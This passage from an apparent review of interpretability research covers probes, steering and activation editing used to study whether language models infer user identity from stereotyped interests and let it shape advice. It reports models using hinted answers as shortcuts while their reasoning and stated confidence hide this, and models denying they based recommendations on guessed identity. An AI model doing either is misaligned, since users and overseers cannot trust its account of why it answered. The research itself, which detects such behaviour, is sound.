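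Two other models trained on the same data averaged only 0.684 and 0.647, which the study presents as evidence that access to the model's own internals helped. But an outside model without this training that only read the conversations averaged 0.828, so the lower scores may partly reflect how well the training suited those two models.

A user can check an explanation of advice without resolving this dispute. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can query a model can test an edit directly instead of asking the model to predict its effect. An explanation can still suggest which edit to try.

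### Reading a user's identity from activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for the label there. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from these numbers. For each possible group *g*, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

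score for *g* = w_g · h + b_g

Here h is the list of activations, w_g is the list of weights for group g and b_g is a constant. The probe picks the group with the highest score. Researchers train it on texts whose correct group they know, then apply it to new texts.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to study what happens when a user's stated identity clashes with stereotypes about their interests. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 14,000 artificial conversations. In some, the user said he was a man and then asked for advice about stereotypically female hobbies, such as clothing design. Others had neutral topics or no stated identity. Neplenbroek also led the later study of conversation topics.

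After up to six rounds, the researchers used four measures:

- **Probe:** they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and applied a probe to the activations at that point.
- **Surprisal:** after the same words, they calculated minus the logarithm of the probability of each group's name. The group with the lowest surprisal is the one the model most expects.
- **Direct question:** the user asked, for example, "What is my gender?"
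- **Indirect request:** the user asked for something that depends on identity, such as books about people from their background.

When users stated an identity and discussed neutral topics, the models mostly retained it. In Llama, the probe still identified it correctly more than 90% of the time at the end of the conversation. When users stated no identity but had stereotyped interests, the models tended to infer one. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama, it did so 24.6% of the time, compared with zero after neutral conversations.

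The table shows what happened when a stated identity and stereotyped interests conflicted.

| Measure | Gemma | Llama and OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and surprisal | Moved towards the stereotyped group for most groups | Moved mainly for gender |
| Direct question | Seldom named the stereotyped group | Seldom named the stereotyped group |
| Indirect request | Named the stereotyped gender in 8 to 26 percentage points more answers | No consistent increase |

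For some groups in Gemma, including White users and non-binary users, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. In Llama, it predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Someone who only asked the models directly would have concluded that the stereotypes had almost no effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models denied basing recommendations on a guess about the user's identity.

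These conversations resemble the conflict version of the party question, but they show a different way a model can misuse a description. A man who likes clothing design should get advice about clothing design. If the model instead infers from this interest that he is a woman, it has turned the description into a label and weighed it against the one he gave.

The probe results need to be interpreted with caution, though. The researchers trained the probes only on users' introductions, then applied them to much longer conversations. After neutral conversations with no stated age, the probes in Llama and Gemma tended to classify the user as a child. Nothing in those conversations suggested the user was a child, so the probes may sometimes have detected something other than an identity the model had inferred.

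Even an accurate probe shows only that the model's internal states contain information about the user. A model could represent the user's gender without using it to recommend a restaurant.

### Steering the model towards another identity

To find out whether a pattern of activations affects the output, researchers have to change it. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes its reply:

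new h = h + N × w_g

Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe's weights for the user's stated group as the direction and adjusted its strength, N. At the end of the clash conversations, the stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated identity more often in their answers. If N was too high, the reply contained only the group's name.

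Steering worked less well for users who had stated no identity. When the researchers steered the models towards "no information", the answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

The successful result shows that this direction can influence what a model writes about the user, but the model may not have relied on the direction before the intervention. A strong enough intervention could produce an effect that never occurs naturally. The study also counted mentions of a group, which doesn't show whether the recommended action changed.

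### Removing a cue from the activations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of a change in recommendations. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations with the same structure. Only one conversation in each pair contained cues associated with a group, such as foods, slang or cultural references, and neither named the group. Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

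The researchers first looked for the layers through which the cues affected the answer. They used *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. At those layers they calculated an *activation contrast*, the difference between the activations with and without the cues:

signal = ‖A(cues) − A(neutral)‖ ÷ ‖A(request alone)‖

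The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. Yan and colleagues then compared this signal with two measures of how the recommendations changed: how different the films' plots were, and how many of the five films GPT-4o associated with the group.

Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models. For these cues, the correlation between the signal and the plot difference, calculated over the 50 pairs of conversations, ranged from 0.39 to 0.82. The highest correlation was 0.87, in Llama, for cues associated with Asian users. Cues associated with White users did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and their correlations were at most 0.34.

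A correlation is not surprising here, because the model computes its answer from these activations. A stronger test was to remove the signal. Yan and colleagues averaged the contrasts for a characteristic, such as race, to get a direction v, and then subtracted that direction from the activations:

new h = h − α × v(v · h)

In Qwen3 8B, with α at 5, this lowered the share of films associated with a racial group by 9 to 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect, so the change was not simply due to disrupting the model. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

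However, an α of 1 already removes the direction completely, and an α of 5 leaves the model with four times the original amount in the opposite direction. The largest reductions therefore come from pushing the model away from the cue, so they overstate how much of the original effect the direction accounts for.

### Telling the model to ignore demographics

Yan and colleagues compared this intervention with a prompt that told the model to ignore demographics. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on conversations that each contained cues for two characteristics. The figures measure how far the recommendations moved away from those given for the targeted cue alone, so higher numbers mean more suppression.

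| Cues in the conversation | Target | Intervention at α = 5 | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | Race | 0.176 | 0.027 |
| Race and gender | Gender | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| Race and age | Race | 0.306 | 0.052 |
| Race and age | Age | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| Gender and age | Gender | 0.078 | 0.028 |
| Gender and age | Age | 0.055 | 0.006 |

The intervention had 2.5 to 9.2 times as much effect as the prompt. The highest ratio comes from the last row, where both effects were small. In Mistral, the prompt backfired for one of the two characteristics in each of the three combinations, moving the recommendations slightly towards the cue.

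This measure may overstate the intervention's effect, because any general drift in the recommendations also moves them away from the target. Counting the films associated with a group is a stricter test. These counts fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and in 3 of those 7 the films associated with the other characteristic were unaffected. In the clearest case, removing the gender direction in Mistral lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen, removing the race direction from conversations with race and age cues lowered the shares of both race-associated and age-associated films by more than 10 points.

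The prompt may also have failed because the topic itself justified the recommendations. Someone who asks about playground games might want children's films whatever age the model infers, so a model could follow an instruction to ignore demographics and still recommend them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a cue's demographic meaning from its topic, which was also a problem in the study of earlier conversations. For the same reason, removing the "age" direction could remove a useful part of the description along with the stereotype.

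### Do activations add anything to the conversation itself?

Probes and similar tools are most useful if they reveal something that a careful reader of the conversation would miss. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether they do, using the questions from CHIVE. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activations. An *activation oracle* answers questions about the activations, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes them in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* lists concepts that appear to be active.

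None of the tools helped the predictor. With Gemma 3 27B as the target, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting tested, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder that writes descriptions produced one explicitly linking the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

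For the party question, such a tool might indicate that the model is representing introversion and a quiet evening. A reader can already see both in the conversation and still wouldn't know whether the advice would differ for an extrovert. The result covers fairly simple behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of the work that the tools may do better on more sophisticated behaviour. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

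### Settling on an answer too early

Internal states can also show *when* a model settles on an answer. If it has already chosen before it works through the problem, the reasoning that follows may only be a justification. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this idea to detect shortcuts. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied promises in a game.)

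Their method cuts off the model's written reasoning after each step and forces it to answer at once. It then measures how concentrated the probabilities of the next token are:

confidence = Σ p(*i*) × log p(*i*)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the model is certain and more negative the less certain it is. With two possible answers, a 50–50 split gives −0.69 and a 95–5 split gives −0.20. The method combines the values from all the steps, so a model that is confident from the start gets a high score.

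The researchers tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on maths and programming problems. In one condition, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In another, they trained the model on problems whose index number was secretly the answer. They classified a reply as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint but wrong without it.

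Replies that used a shortcut tended to show high confidence early, while in other replies confidence rose gradually. The method scored a shortcut reply higher than a faithful one 78 to 83% of the time on maths problems with the professor's hint, and 64 to 71% of the time on programming problems with such a hint. GPT-4o, which only read the reasoning, was less accurate overall. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable, because it was often lower when they had used a shortcut.

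Nobody has shown that this method works for advice, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Early certainty is suspicious on a hard maths problem because solving one normally takes several steps. But if someone writes, "The last party left me in bed for two days," a model might reasonably decide at once to recommend staying home. Early commitment therefore doesn't show whether the model followed the word "introvert" or a decisive fact. The method also depends on a short answer, and the first word of a page of advice may reveal little about what the model will recommend.

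### Why a label's effect doesn't mean the description was ignored

Probes and interventions can together show that a model represents a label and that the label affects its advice, but they can still mislead readers about the effect of the description. Suppose a model adds up the evidence in log-odds. The word "introvert" adds 2 in favour of staying home, and "I have looked forward to this for weeks" subtracts 1.5. If the prompt contains both, the total is 0.5, or a 62% probability of advice to stay home.

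A probe finds the label in the activations. When the researchers remove the label's direction, the probability of advising against going falls from 62% to 18%, and the model recommends going. Both results are what one would expect from a model that uses only the label. But the description also had an effect: the sentence about looking forward to the party had lowered the original probability from 88% to 62%, which was not enough to change the recommendation.

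Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model ignored a description it used. If they remove a direction associated with the description and the advice stays the same, the model may still be using the description, because other directions or layers can hold the same information. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still find the user's characteristics after their intervention. To find out whether a model ignored a description, researchers still need a test that varies labels and descriptions independently.
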